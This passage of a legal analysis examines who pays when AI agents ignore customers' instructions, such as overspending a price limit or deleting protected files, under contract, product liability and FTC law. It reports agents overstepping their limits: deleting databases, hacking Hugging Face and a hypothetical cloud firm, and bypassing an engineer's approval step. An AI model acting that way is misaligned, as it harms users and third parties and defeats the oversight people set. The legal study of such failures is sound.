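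The test gives different results for different losses when applied to OpenAI's rules for agents. A customer might well agree to be responsible for purchases that match their instructions, and perhaps for the results of vague instructions. The traveller would be very unlikely to agree to pay whenever the agent ignores a limit they set. If a European court interpreted the clause as requiring this, the court could refuse to apply it. Courts must also interpret unclear terms in the way most favourable to the consumer.

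OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* are much closer to these rules than its American terms are. OpenAI promises consumers reasonable skill and care, does not cap its liability to them, and lets them sue in their local courts. The rules for agents are part of the European contract and prevail over the general terms if the two conflict, but they cannot remove statutory rights. European business users, including freelancers, have far less protection than consumers because they are subject to the American liability cap and have to go to court in San Francisco.

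Anthropic's written terms are slightly less generous. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the EEA caps liability at €100 or six months' fees, except where the law prevents Anthropic from limiting it. Consumers can sue in their local courts. A free user in the UK may be in the weakest position, because they lack most of the rights to quality and face a £100 cap. That user would have to rely on the duty of care, the rule on damaged data and the fairness test.

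Neither company requires arbitration in Europe. In the UK, an arbitration clause is automatically unfair to a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less, so it could not stop the traveller or most photo owners from going to court.

### A promise to ask before paying

Some providers say their agents ask before they pay. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, an article from India's institute of chartered accountants, reports that the AI company Perplexity's browser agent requires explicit permission before it completes a purchase. A provider's own statement to that effect would be specific enough to enforce, because it describes what the agent does at an identifiable moment and the customer can check whether the agent asked by comparing the conversation with the payment record.

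In the United States, the statement could be an express warranty or an ordinary contractual promise, but the provider would invoke its entire-agreement clause. The customer has a better argument if the promise appears in the product, such as beside a setting switched on after subscribing, because the parol evidence rule excludes earlier statements but not later ones. The liability cap and the exclusion of consequential losses would still limit the customer's claim.

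In the UK, the promise would count as part of the description of digital content. What a provider says about a service becomes a term of the contract if the customer takes it into account when deciding to buy or use the service. In the EU, a provider is responsible for its public statements unless it did not know about them and had no reason to, corrected them before the sale, or can show that they could not have influenced the customer. A general warning about errors does not clearly correct a specific promise about payments.

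The exact wording of the provider's promise matters. A provider that says "the agent always asks before paying" promises a result, whereas one that says "we designed the agent to ask before significant purchases" mostly promises an effort and leaves room to argue about what is significant. A customer who has told the agent to stop asking cannot rely on either promise. Keeping a screenshot is useful because companies often rewrite their product pages. If the provider knew that the promise was false, its advertising may also be a deceptive practice, regardless of the contract's terms.

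### The case for disclaimers

Providers can reasonably argue for limiting their liability because language models' output varies, and customers know or should know this. OpenAI's terms attribute possible mistakes to the "probabilistic nature of machine learning". But ordinary code can enforce a spending limit whatever the model selects, so unpredictability is a better excuse for choosing a disappointing hotel than for exceeding the spending limit by $220.

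The low price is a stronger argument for limiting liability. A provider that charges $20 a month does not know whether a customer will use the agent to buy eggs or a car. If it had to cover every loss in full, it might charge careful customers more to pay for the mistakes of careless ones, or stop its agents from making large purchases. Anthropic states that it would not offer its services on the same terms without the limitations. The low price justifies some cap, but it is harder to see why a provider should also exclude direct losses below the cap. OpenAI serves European consumers without a monetary cap, which suggests it can manage the risk, though there may have been too few claims to tell.

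Customers also make choices that the provider cannot, such as which accounts to connect, how to word an instruction and whether to hand over a card without a limit. It seems fair for someone who switches off confirmations to bear more of the risk. But the traveller gave clear instructions, as OpenAI's rules require, and the agent ignored them. Supervision would not always help, since the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds.

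A provider could accept a limited duty instead of disclaiming nearly everything. Loyal Agents proposes terms in which companies take on defined duties, such as obedience and asking for confirmation. It notes that a company building an agent on someone else's model can do this even if the model's developer does not. For instance, a provider could promise to refund anything the agent spends above a limit the customer set in its settings, up to $1,000 a year. The provider would know its maximum cost per customer in advance, and could reduce that cost by making the agent stay within the limit.

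## Is an agent that ignores instructions a negligently made or defective product?

A customer whose contract claim is weak may still be able to sue in tort, the part of private law that covers wrongs other than breaches of contract. A company is liable in negligence if it owed someone reasonable care and harmed them by failing to take it. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Either claim could help the photo owner, but the traveller would probably recover nothing because courts seldom award compensation in tort for pure economic loss.

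### Why lost photos may count when lost money does not

In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It got nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from four further batches, because that loss did not result from any physical damage.

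American courts reach similar results under the economic loss rule. Without it, one careless act could make a company liable to a huge number of people who lost money indirectly. Courts also assume that people can allocate financial risks by contract, which is not very realistic for a consumer who clicked through a provider's standard terms.

The $620 fare is a pure economic loss, since the agent damaged nothing the traveller owned. Negligence law usually doesn't compensate such losses, but English courts may allow a claim if the defendant assumed responsibility for a task and the claimant reasonably relied on it. Some American states have similar exceptions for professional services. A provider that advertises an agent to "handle your bookings" arguably assumed that responsibility. However, in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the case that established the English exception, the claimant lost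 because of a disclaimer. A British consumer could at least challenge a provider's disclaimer as unfair.

The photo owner has to show that deleting files damages property. A laptop stores files as physical states of its drive, and deletion eventually changes those states, so the owner can argue that the agent damaged the laptop. In insurance disputes, American courts have disagreed about whether losing data counts as property damage. A federal court in Arizona decided in 2000 that "physical damage" could include lost data and functionality, but a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data and software were not tangible property. The argument is weaker for photos stored in the cloud, because the photo owner doesn't own the drive.

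### What would a careful provider have done?

American judges sometimes assess reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this formula, a defendant is negligent if it omitted a precaution whose burden *B* was smaller than the probability *P* of harm multiplied by the size *L* of the loss (*B* < *P* × *L*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent wrongly deletes files in one of every 10,000 clean-up tasks, with an average loss of $500. The expected loss is then 5 cents per task. Moving deleted files to a recoverable folder for 30 days might cost less than a cent, so a provider that omits this precaution looks negligent. Asking the user to approve the deletions might take 20 seconds, worth about 8 cents at $15 an hour. That is more than the expected loss, so by this calculation a provider need not ask every user. But a customer who explicitly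 requested a confirmation has already decided that it is worth the time, so the provider can hardly cite that time as a reason to skip it.

Proving what went wrong inside the model would be much harder. Some members of IMDA's working group in Singapore thought a claimant would find it nearly impossible to identify the fault, because a model's behaviour depends on the quantity and quality of its training data as well as its code. Other members replied that courts already deal with difficult evidence. A photo owner can avoid part of this problem by basing the claim on the missing safeguard instead of the model, and would then need to show only that a recoverable folder was practical and would have saved the photos.

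### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) explicitly makes software a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. So does a company that sells an agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. If a defective model from another developer made the agent defective, the customer can claim the full loss from either company. Non-commercial free and open-source software is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial agent is liable for the software's defects.

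Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain types of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property other than the defective product, unless the owner used the property exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

The family photos are covered, but the $620 fare is not, because pure economic loss alone does not trigger liability. The rule for data is stricter than the one for property, since it excludes files used for both work and leisure, while a laptop used for both is covered. William Baude's lecture notes would therefore have been excluded even if he had lived in the EU and had no copy.

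Compensation for data includes the cost of recovering it. There is no material loss if the owner can restore the files from a backup for free. If the photos are permanently lost, the main loss is sentimental, and the directive leaves compensation for such losses to national law. French courts award this compensation relatively generously, whereas German law mostly limits it to cases such as injury to body or health.

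### When is an agent defective under the directive?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is safety, not fitness for use, so an agent that books bad hotels may be useless without being defective. An agent that deletes files it was told to keep endangers the customer's data, which the directive protects.

A provider cannot make a defective agent safe just by warning that it may act unexpectedly. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This largely defeats the defence that language models are unpredictable, but it does not settle how often an agent may fail before it counts as defective. A provider could argue that nobody expects software to be perfect, and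 the photo owner could reply that people do expect an agent to obey an explicit instruction not to delete something.

The customer has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but several rules make this easier. Once the customer has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. The provider's records of the conversation and the agent's actions would be an obvious request. Courts can protect trade secrets during this process. They must presume a defect in any of these situations, although the provider can rebut the presumption:

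- The provider fails to disclose the evidence it was required to disclose.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules that were meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. The directive's example is an exploding glass bottle.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the customer has shown that a defect is likely.

A customer who relies on the AI system's complexity does not have to explain how the system works. In the photo example, the instruction and the deletion together might also amount to an obvious malfunction, but no reported judgment has yet applied the new rules to an AI agent.

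The provider can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while it controlled the product. This would be difficult for wrongful deletions, which users have publicly reported since at least 2025. A court can reduce compensation if the customer was also at fault, for example by switching off a confirmation step. A third party's contribution to the harm, such as an attacker exploiting a vulnerability in the agent, does not reduce compensation.

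The provider's terms cannot limit or exclude this liability, so OpenAI's exclusion of liability for lost data and Anthropic's €100 cap would not affect the photo owner's claim under the directive.

### When and where the directive applies

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from the original text's 9 December (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Older products remain subject to the 1985 directive, under which it was disputed whether software was a product. The 1985 directive also made consumers bear the first €500 of property damage, which the new directive does not (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

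This date creates a problem for agents that were already on sale but receive frequent updates. An update brings an existing agent under the new rules only if it is a "substantial modification". Where product safety law sets no other threshold, the update must change the agent's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and must also change or increase the hazard. An update that lets a chatbot delete files for the first time would probably qualify, but one that only makes the model somewhat better might not. Customers whose photos were deleted may therefore have to argue about which version of the agent deleted them.

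Member states had until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law. With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had prepared draft legislation, seven were at an earlier stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria was still consulting on a draft in November and had no government bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

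The delays matter because a directive generally does not bind private companies until a country transposes it, so a customer in a country that has missed the deadline cannot rely on it directly against a provider. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the customer may be able to claim compensation from the state. Some differences between countries will remain after transposition. Finland, for example, does not allow manufacturers to argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

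Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old directive and does not clearly cover software supplied online. But Northern Ireland has to implement the new directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. A photo owner in Belfast could therefore have a better claim than one in London.

The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, and members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

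### American tests for a defective design

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and states use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Many states also require the customer to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

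California lets customers prove a design defect with either the consumer expectations test or the risk-benefit test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its Supreme Court held that once a customer shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited the consumer expectations test to cases that ordinary people can judge from everyday experience.

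The photo owner could argue that anyone can understand what went wrong when an agent deletes what it was told to keep. The provider would argue that the reliability of language models is a technical question and ask for the risk-utility test. That test may not help the provider much, because the owner could then compare the agent with a safer design.

### Is a limit outside the model a safer design?

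A limit in ordinary code is a strong candidate for a safer design because it works whatever action the model selects. The agent's tools could block any payment over $400, or every payment until the customer presses a button. For files, the provider could lock a folder or make every deletion reversible.

Such designs are feasible. Replit and Railway both added such safeguards after agents deleted customers' databases. US federal courts do not admit evidence of repairs made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective, since this could discourage companies from making them. But they can admit it to show that a safer design was possible, if the company disputes that. The EU directive similarly prevents courts from finding a defect solely because the manufacturer later released an update.

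A provider could object that enforcing a limit requires interpreting the customer's instruction. Code can compare $620 with $400, but it cannot identify "the family photos" without a list of files or a folder. A model that translates the instruction into a rule may get it wrong. Moving deleted files to a recoverable folder avoids this problem because it protects all of them, including ones the customer forgot to mention.

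Safeguards can also make an agent less useful. A customer who has to approve every click may save little effort by having an agent book a flight. That is a good reason to skip confirmation for trivial actions, but a weak reason to skip it for a $620 payment or the permanent deletion of a folder.

Making a safeguard optional may not be enough to avoid liability. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), New York's highest court ruled for a manufacturer that had offered a safety feature as an option, but only because the buyer, a bus company, knew the product well and could judge whether it needed the feature. Most consumers know much less about AI agents than that company knew about buses.

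### Are AI systems products in the United States?

American courts have usually treated standalone software as a service rather than a product, as Haykel (2025) notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. That has begun to change. In litigation over social media in 2023, a federal judge in California examined each feature separately to decide whether it resembled a product. A state judge in parallel cases rejected the strict product liability claims but let negligence claims continue. A customer may therefore be able to sue over careless design even if a court doesn't consider the software a product.

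The best-known ruling on generative AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component of the app.

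This distinction could help the photo owner, because deleting files does not express an idea. But the ruling came before trial, does not bind other courts and concerned a death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it.

In August 2025, a jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving software. According to Haykel, this was the first such verdict over Autopilot. It shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer responsible even when a person was supposed to supervise the system. The case offers little guidance on whether an online agent is a product, because a car obviously is one.

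### California's AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A provider therefore cannot escape liability by saying that the agent decided on its own to delete the photos.

AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new claim. The photo owner still has to prove negligence or a defect, and the provider can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the customer was partly at fault. The law leaves the economic loss rule in place. It also applies to people who use AI, so a customer whose agent harms someone else cannot use that defence either.

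The proposed AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go much further by treating AI systems as products under federal law. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The bill would also restrict terms that waive customers' rights. The introduced version's definition of harm appears to include financial injury, which could help the traveller.

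### Singapore's hypothetical case

The IMDA paper examines who would be liable if Alice's agent hacked into a cloud company, Z, to get her into a popular class. Company Y supplies the agent for everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings. Y's terms prohibit illegal uses, warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and make users responsible for what it does. Alice keeps her personal data and card details, with a payment limit, in a document hosted by Z. With every new task, she repeats her instruction to ask first.

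The hack succeeds although Z has industry-standard security. It prolongs a maintenance outage and costs Z money. It also makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. Z and its customers want compensation, so Alice is a possible defendant even though the agent disregarded her instruction.

The group first considered negligence. It agreed that harm to Z and the others was foreseeable, but doubted that Y's relationship with them was close enough for Y to owe them a duty of care, since Y might then owe one to the whole world. But members also pointed out that companies design agents for use at scale and are expected to fix their vulnerabilities. Singapore's courts apply the same basic test of duty to physical and economic losses, so the claims would not fail just because the losses were financial.

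Assuming that there was a duty, the group considered what each party could have done.

| Party | Possible precautions | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions, block illegal acts and disclose known weaknesses | It cannot anticipate every use |
| Maker of the browser tool | Block websites known to be harmful | The tool worked as intended |
| Company Y | Test how well the agent follows instructions, add safeguards and provide approval steps | It had warned users about unexpected actions |
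| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first and monitor it | She gave the instruction, and constant monitoring is a heavy burden |
| Company Z | Keep agents out, for instance with a CAPTCHA test | It already had standard security |

The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". The agent's reasoning text could help her if a court accepted it as reliable, because it suggests that the agent would have ignored a better-worded instruction too. Without that evidence, it would be difficult and expensive to establish whether the model, Y's design or Alice's prompt caused the hack.

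Members also disagreed about whether the harm was too remote. The law usually requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the way it happens. A company with a trading agent can foresee financial losses even if it never imagined that the agent would steal from other accounts. But hacking is an extreme step for an assistant that books classes. Some members replied that companies know agents behave unpredictably and accept that risk when they release them. The group had heard of a real agent that needed an engineering manager's approval to release a software fix and found a way around the approval step because the manager was off work in another time zone.

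Under strict liability, Z and its customers would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The group considered making the model developer, Y and other businesses jointly liable, with one company paying the victims and then recovering shares from the rest. This would spare victims the technical dispute, but some members feared that open-ended liability would keep companies out of the market and that careful companies would pay as much as careless ones. Users might also become less careful. Possible compromises included capping liability, or limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or sales to consumers.

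The group did not decide who should bear an unforeseeable loss when everyone took reasonable care. It suggested considering how clearly companies disclosed the risks, who profits from the agent, whether users reasonably relied on it and who has insurance. The group included lawyers from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but the paper does not represent their employers' positions.

This question is more relevant to the hack than to the flight and photo examples. Overspending and deleting files are familiar failures, and ordinary code can prevent many of them, so a provider without such safeguards would struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

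The EU directive would not help in the Singapore case either. Z is a company and cannot claim under it. Z's customers lost money because their data leaked, and the directive covers destroyed or corrupted data, not leaks. The customers would have to rely on data protection law or prove negligence.

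## When is it an unfair or deceptive practice under United States law?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can enforce it without proving a breach of contract. The economic loss rule, which probably defeats the traveller's negligence claim, does not apply. An arbitration clause in the provider's terms does not bind the FTC, because the agency never agreed to it. But customers cannot sue under section 5 themselves, so a traveller who wants compensation has to wait for the FTC to act or use a similar state law.

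### Deception

Under a 1983 policy statement, the FTC must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the FTC does not have to prove that the practice deceived any particular customer.

Suppose a provider advertises its booking agent with the slogan "It does what you tell it". A reasonable customer would expect the agent not to pay $620 when the limit is $400, but would not expect to like every hotel it picks. The provider might call the slogan puffery, which is vague praise that nobody takes literally. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) classes lines such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery. Sayyed, who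 ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, would require surveys or similar evidence before the agency attributes a hidden promise to such advertising. The booking agent's slogan is more specific, since anyone can compare an instruction with a purchase.

A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. For a claim that an agent follows instructions, that basis would presumably include tests on the kinds of tasks customers give the agent, including long ones.

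The FTC does not have to prove intent, so a provider that sincerely believes its slogan can still violate section 5. The slogan misleads hardly anyone if the agent exceeds a price limit once in ten million bookings. But if the provider's own records show one failure in 100, customers who hear only the slogan misjudge the risk, and the missing figure is probably a material omission. The provider also can no longer claim a reasonable basis for the slogan. Its position worsens each month that it neither fixes the fault nor tells customers about it.

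A warning in the terms of service would not help much, because the FTC has long held that fine print does not correct a prominent claim. Sayyed, who criticises the agency on many other points, agrees.

### Unfairness

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test applies even if the provider promised nothing about its agent.

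A small harm to a large number of people can be a substantial injury, according to a 1985 appeals court decision cited in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). In *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988), a pest control company had promised customers a fixed annual fee and then raised it. About 207,000 customers paid roughly $7 million extra, or $34 each. The court upheld the FTC's finding of unfairness, even though each customer's complaint was only an ordinary breach of contract.

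Losses in the flight example add up in the same way. Suppose customers give an agent two million bookings a year with a price limit, and the average overpayment is $220 (these figures are invented). If the agent exceeds the limit once in 1,000 bookings, 2,000 customers lose a total of $440,000. If it does so once in 100, the total is $4.4 million.

The provider could argue that customers benefit from an agent that works quickly and without interruptions, but the FTC would ask what customers would lose if the provider added the missing safeguard. They would lose almost nothing if the provider blocked payments above a limit they had stated. The argument for unfairness is weaker if the instruction was to find a quiet hotel, because no simple check can enforce that.

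The closest precedent for unreliable AI is the FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. The FTC alleged that its facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. EPIC notes that the agency specifically objected that Rite Aid had failed to test or monitor the system's accuracy. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security, so no court examined the theory. Rite Aid's shoppers also had not chosen the system, whereas the traveller chose the agent.

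An unfairness claim is weaker for the photo owner than for the traveller, because the FTC does not normally count emotional distress as substantial injury, though it would count the cost of trying to recover the files. Deception may be the better theory for lost photos, since it requires no proof of injury.

### When could the customer have avoided the loss?

In *FTC v. Amazon* (2016), a federal judge found that Amazon had unfairly billed parents for things their children bought inside games. At first, Amazon did not ask for a password for these purchases. Many of the games were free to download, and the judge held that parents could not reasonably avoid charges they did not know were possible. The judge also counted the time parents spent seeking refunds as an injury. Amazon later agreed to a refund process for more than $70 million in charges.

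The traveller knew that the agent could pay, which makes their position weaker than the parents', but they had told it when not to. The provider would argue that the traveller could have watched the agent or put a $400 cap on the card. Constant supervision defeats the purpose of an agent, and a customer has little reason to set a separate cap if they think the typed limit already works. Whether the loss was avoidable therefore depends largely on what the provider told the traveller.

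If the provider displays a notice beside the text box saying that the agent sometimes exceeds typed limits, and offers an enforced cap one click away, a customer who ignores both could reasonably have avoided the loss. The same may be true of a customer who changed nothing after the agent overspent last month. A customer who switched off confirmations could have avoided an unconfirmed purchase, but not necessarily one above the price limit they had left in place.

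Courts also consider whether customers could have limited the damage afterwards, for example by using the 24-hour cancellation rule for flights. The provider cannot use this argument against customers who booked a flight for the next day or who relied on the agent's report of the wrong price.

Sayyed notes that the FTC traditionally looks closely before it brings a case over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, since sellers who make false claims about them tend to lose customers. AI subscriptions are often cheap and people use them constantly, but a single customer can hardly evaluate an agent for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks.

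### Cases on overstated AI abilities

The FTC's AI cases so far have mostly concerned advertising. In one case, DoNotPay sold a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, paid $193,000 and agreed to notify past subscribers. The January 2025 order prohibits it from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a professional.

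Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text because the company had built it for academic writing. The FTC's August 2025 order required Workado to have evidence for future claims and to email its customers about the case, but not to pay them anything. An agent provider could make the same mistake by testing its agent on short, simple bookings, then advertising it as reliable for every kind of task.

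The FTC sued Air AI in August 2025. The company had sold entrepreneurs and small businesses a conversational AI that it said could replace human customer service staff, and had made promises about earnings and refunds. The agency alleged that some buyers lost as much as $250,000, and asked a federal court for a permanent injunction and compensation. The FTC uses section 5 to protect small businesses as well as households, which matters for people like Lemkin and Crane.

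By contrast, in December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. The agency had imposed the order in 2024 over the objections of Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr created deceptive material itself, or that it knew or had reason to know its users would break the law. That reasoning offers little protection to the provider in the flight example, because the booking agent's own failure costs the provider's customer money, whereas Rytr's users might have deceived other people.

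Even a successful case may not return the $620. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that section 13(b) of the Act, the FTC's usual route to court, does not allow the agency to obtain refunds. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (VanDruff and Cahill, 2026) describes a push in April 2026 to restore that power. Without it, the FTC can seek refunds if the company broke a specific rule, as the agency alleged in the Air AI case. Otherwise, it must first win an administrative order and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A provider's knowledge can therefore determine whether customers get money back, even though it is irrelevant to whether the provider violated section 5.

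An FTC order also has to be specific. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required reasonable data security without defining what that meant. An order to "follow customers' instructions" could fail for the same reason. An order requiring the provider to block payments above a customer's stated limit would be much easier to defend.

### The proposed statement on suppressed accuracy

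In July 2026, the FTC proposed a theory of deception that covers more than exaggerated advertising. President Trump had directed the FTC in a December 2025 executive order to address state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs of AI models", according to the agency's press release (FTC, 2026). The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0.

The FTC's theory of deception begins with what consumers expect an AI system to optimise for. Drawing partly on the marketing of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the FTC argues that AI companies have explicitly and implicitly presented their systems as aiming for the best possible output within the limits of technology and resources. It adds that people accept AI output without checking it more than 90% of the time. It therefore considers a company likely to deceive consumers if it steers a system "away from the objectives set by or reasonably expected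 by users" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC takes aim at AI accuracy*, 2026). Clear, prominent and persistent disclosure can prevent the deception, but a sentence in the terms of service is unlikely to be enough.

The proposal targets deliberate steering, especially for what the FTC considers ideological reasons. One footnote distinguishes steering from hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limitations, and another exempts some refusals and limits imposed for cybersecurity. The proposal was not written to address shopping agents that disobey instructions, and how far its reasoning applies to such an agent depends on why the agent failed.

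If the agent paid $620 through an unintended error, the footnote on hallucinations suggests that the theory does not apply. The theory fits very well if the provider secretly configured the agent to prefer airlines that pay it a commission, or to complete purchases even when customers ask it to wait. The user set the $400 limit and the confirmation requirement as objectives, and the provider chose to override them. The theory would still apply even though the motive was commercial rather than ideological.

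The case is harder when a provider trains its agent to finish as many tasks as possible, discovers that this also makes it skip confirmations, and releases it anyway. The provider did not intend this effect but chose to accept it. It could call the problem a technical limitation, to which one could reply that ordinary code could have blocked the payment, so the failure was not the best result that technology and resources allowed. The case is easier under the FTC's older rules on deception, which depend only on whether customers got a misleading impression, not on whether the provider steered the agent's behavior.

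Sayyed thinks the FTC has assumed the industry-wide promise instead of proving it, and that it treats some hidden objectives more harshly than others. He would limit the theory to things an outsider can verify, such as whether a system "followed a stated constraint". Even his narrower version would therefore cover a hidden decision to ignore a price limit. The International Center for Law & Economics, which examined what the major AI providers tell customers, doubts that the FTC has any viable basis for enforcement.

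### The conflict with state AI laws

The FTC also argues in the proposal that section 5 overrides some state laws. Its main example is Colorado's AI Act, which it says appears to force companies to alter their models' output for ideological purposes. The FTC argues that a company that obeys the Act without adequate disclosure may be deceiving its customers, and that federal law displaces the Act to the extent that the two conflict.

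EPIC wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It objects that only Congress could override these laws, and that Congress has tried to block state AI regulation and failed. EPIC also disputes the account of what consumers expect, arguing that compliance cannot be deceptive because a reasonable consumer assumes that companies obey the law, including state laws against discrimination. It adds that the discrimination these laws aim to prevent is more likely to violate section 5 than compliance is.

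Sayyed reaches a similar result on the override with a different argument. A company can satisfy both governments by following Colorado's law and telling customers that it does, so there is no conflict of the kind that would displace state law. This seems right on the FTC's own reasoning, since the agency accepts that disclosure changes what customers expect. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) also points out that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue.

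The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not appear to have been finalised. Its comment period ended on 31 July, and the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. Even a final version should not affect the traveller's rights under ordinary state consumer law, because a rule against misleading customers does not require a company to alter a model's output.

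### Ferguson on "rogue" agents

The FTC became more interested in AI agents after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, Chairman Ferguson rejected the idea that companies can blame the agent. He promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" as long as he is chairman (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "what do we do about the tool?" (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). He added that when companies had claimed to lose control of a system, the audit trails later showed it doing what someone had told it to do.

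This argument fits a hacking test in which the developer told the agent to attack something. It fits the flight example less well, because there the tool did what its user had told it not to do. Brinsa raises the same difficulty about PocketOS, whose agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access people had given it. The better reading for consumers is that somebody chose to give it that access. In contract law, calling the agent a tool makes the customer responsible for its purchases, but Ferguson uses the same word to hold the company that built and configured it responsible for the harm.

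His remarks are not law, and he did not announce a rule about shopping agents that disobey customers. He also said that the country should try its existing laws before passing new ones. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, likewise believes that existing law covers dangerous AI products, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some experts are less confident. Unlike Section 5, criminal hacking statutes require a person to access a computer intentionally, which is one reason Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that they fit agents badly.

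On 30 September, a senior FTC official said the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs. The official said the agency would demand information and testimony from executives, including those at METR, a research group that has investigated incidents for Anthropic and OpenAI. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls this the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents. The hacking incidents made the investigation more urgent, so unwanted purchases may receive little attention. But the FTC can compel companies to hand over internal records, which could include the failure rates that providers have not published.

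Zweifel-Keegan infers from Ferguson's comments on audit trails that companies will need logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the system enforced. This is a prediction, not a legal requirement. A provider could use such logs to show that a customer had raised the limit to $700, even if the customer had forgotten doing so. In the flight example, the same logs would prove the customer's case.

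### What state laws add

Every state has its own law against deceptive practices, and many also prohibit unfair ones. States can bring cases, as California has done against OpenAI. More importantly for the traveller, nearly all of these laws let consumers sue. Many also let them recover legal fees, which can make a $620 claim worth a lawyer's time.

The amounts vary widely. Those in the table apply if the traveller lost the whole $620 fare and has already proved that a violation caused the loss.

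| State | What the traveller could recover from the provider |
|---|---|
| New York | $620, or up to $1,000 if the violation was wilful or knowing |
| Massachusetts | $620, or between $1,240 and $1,860 if the violation was wilful or knowing |
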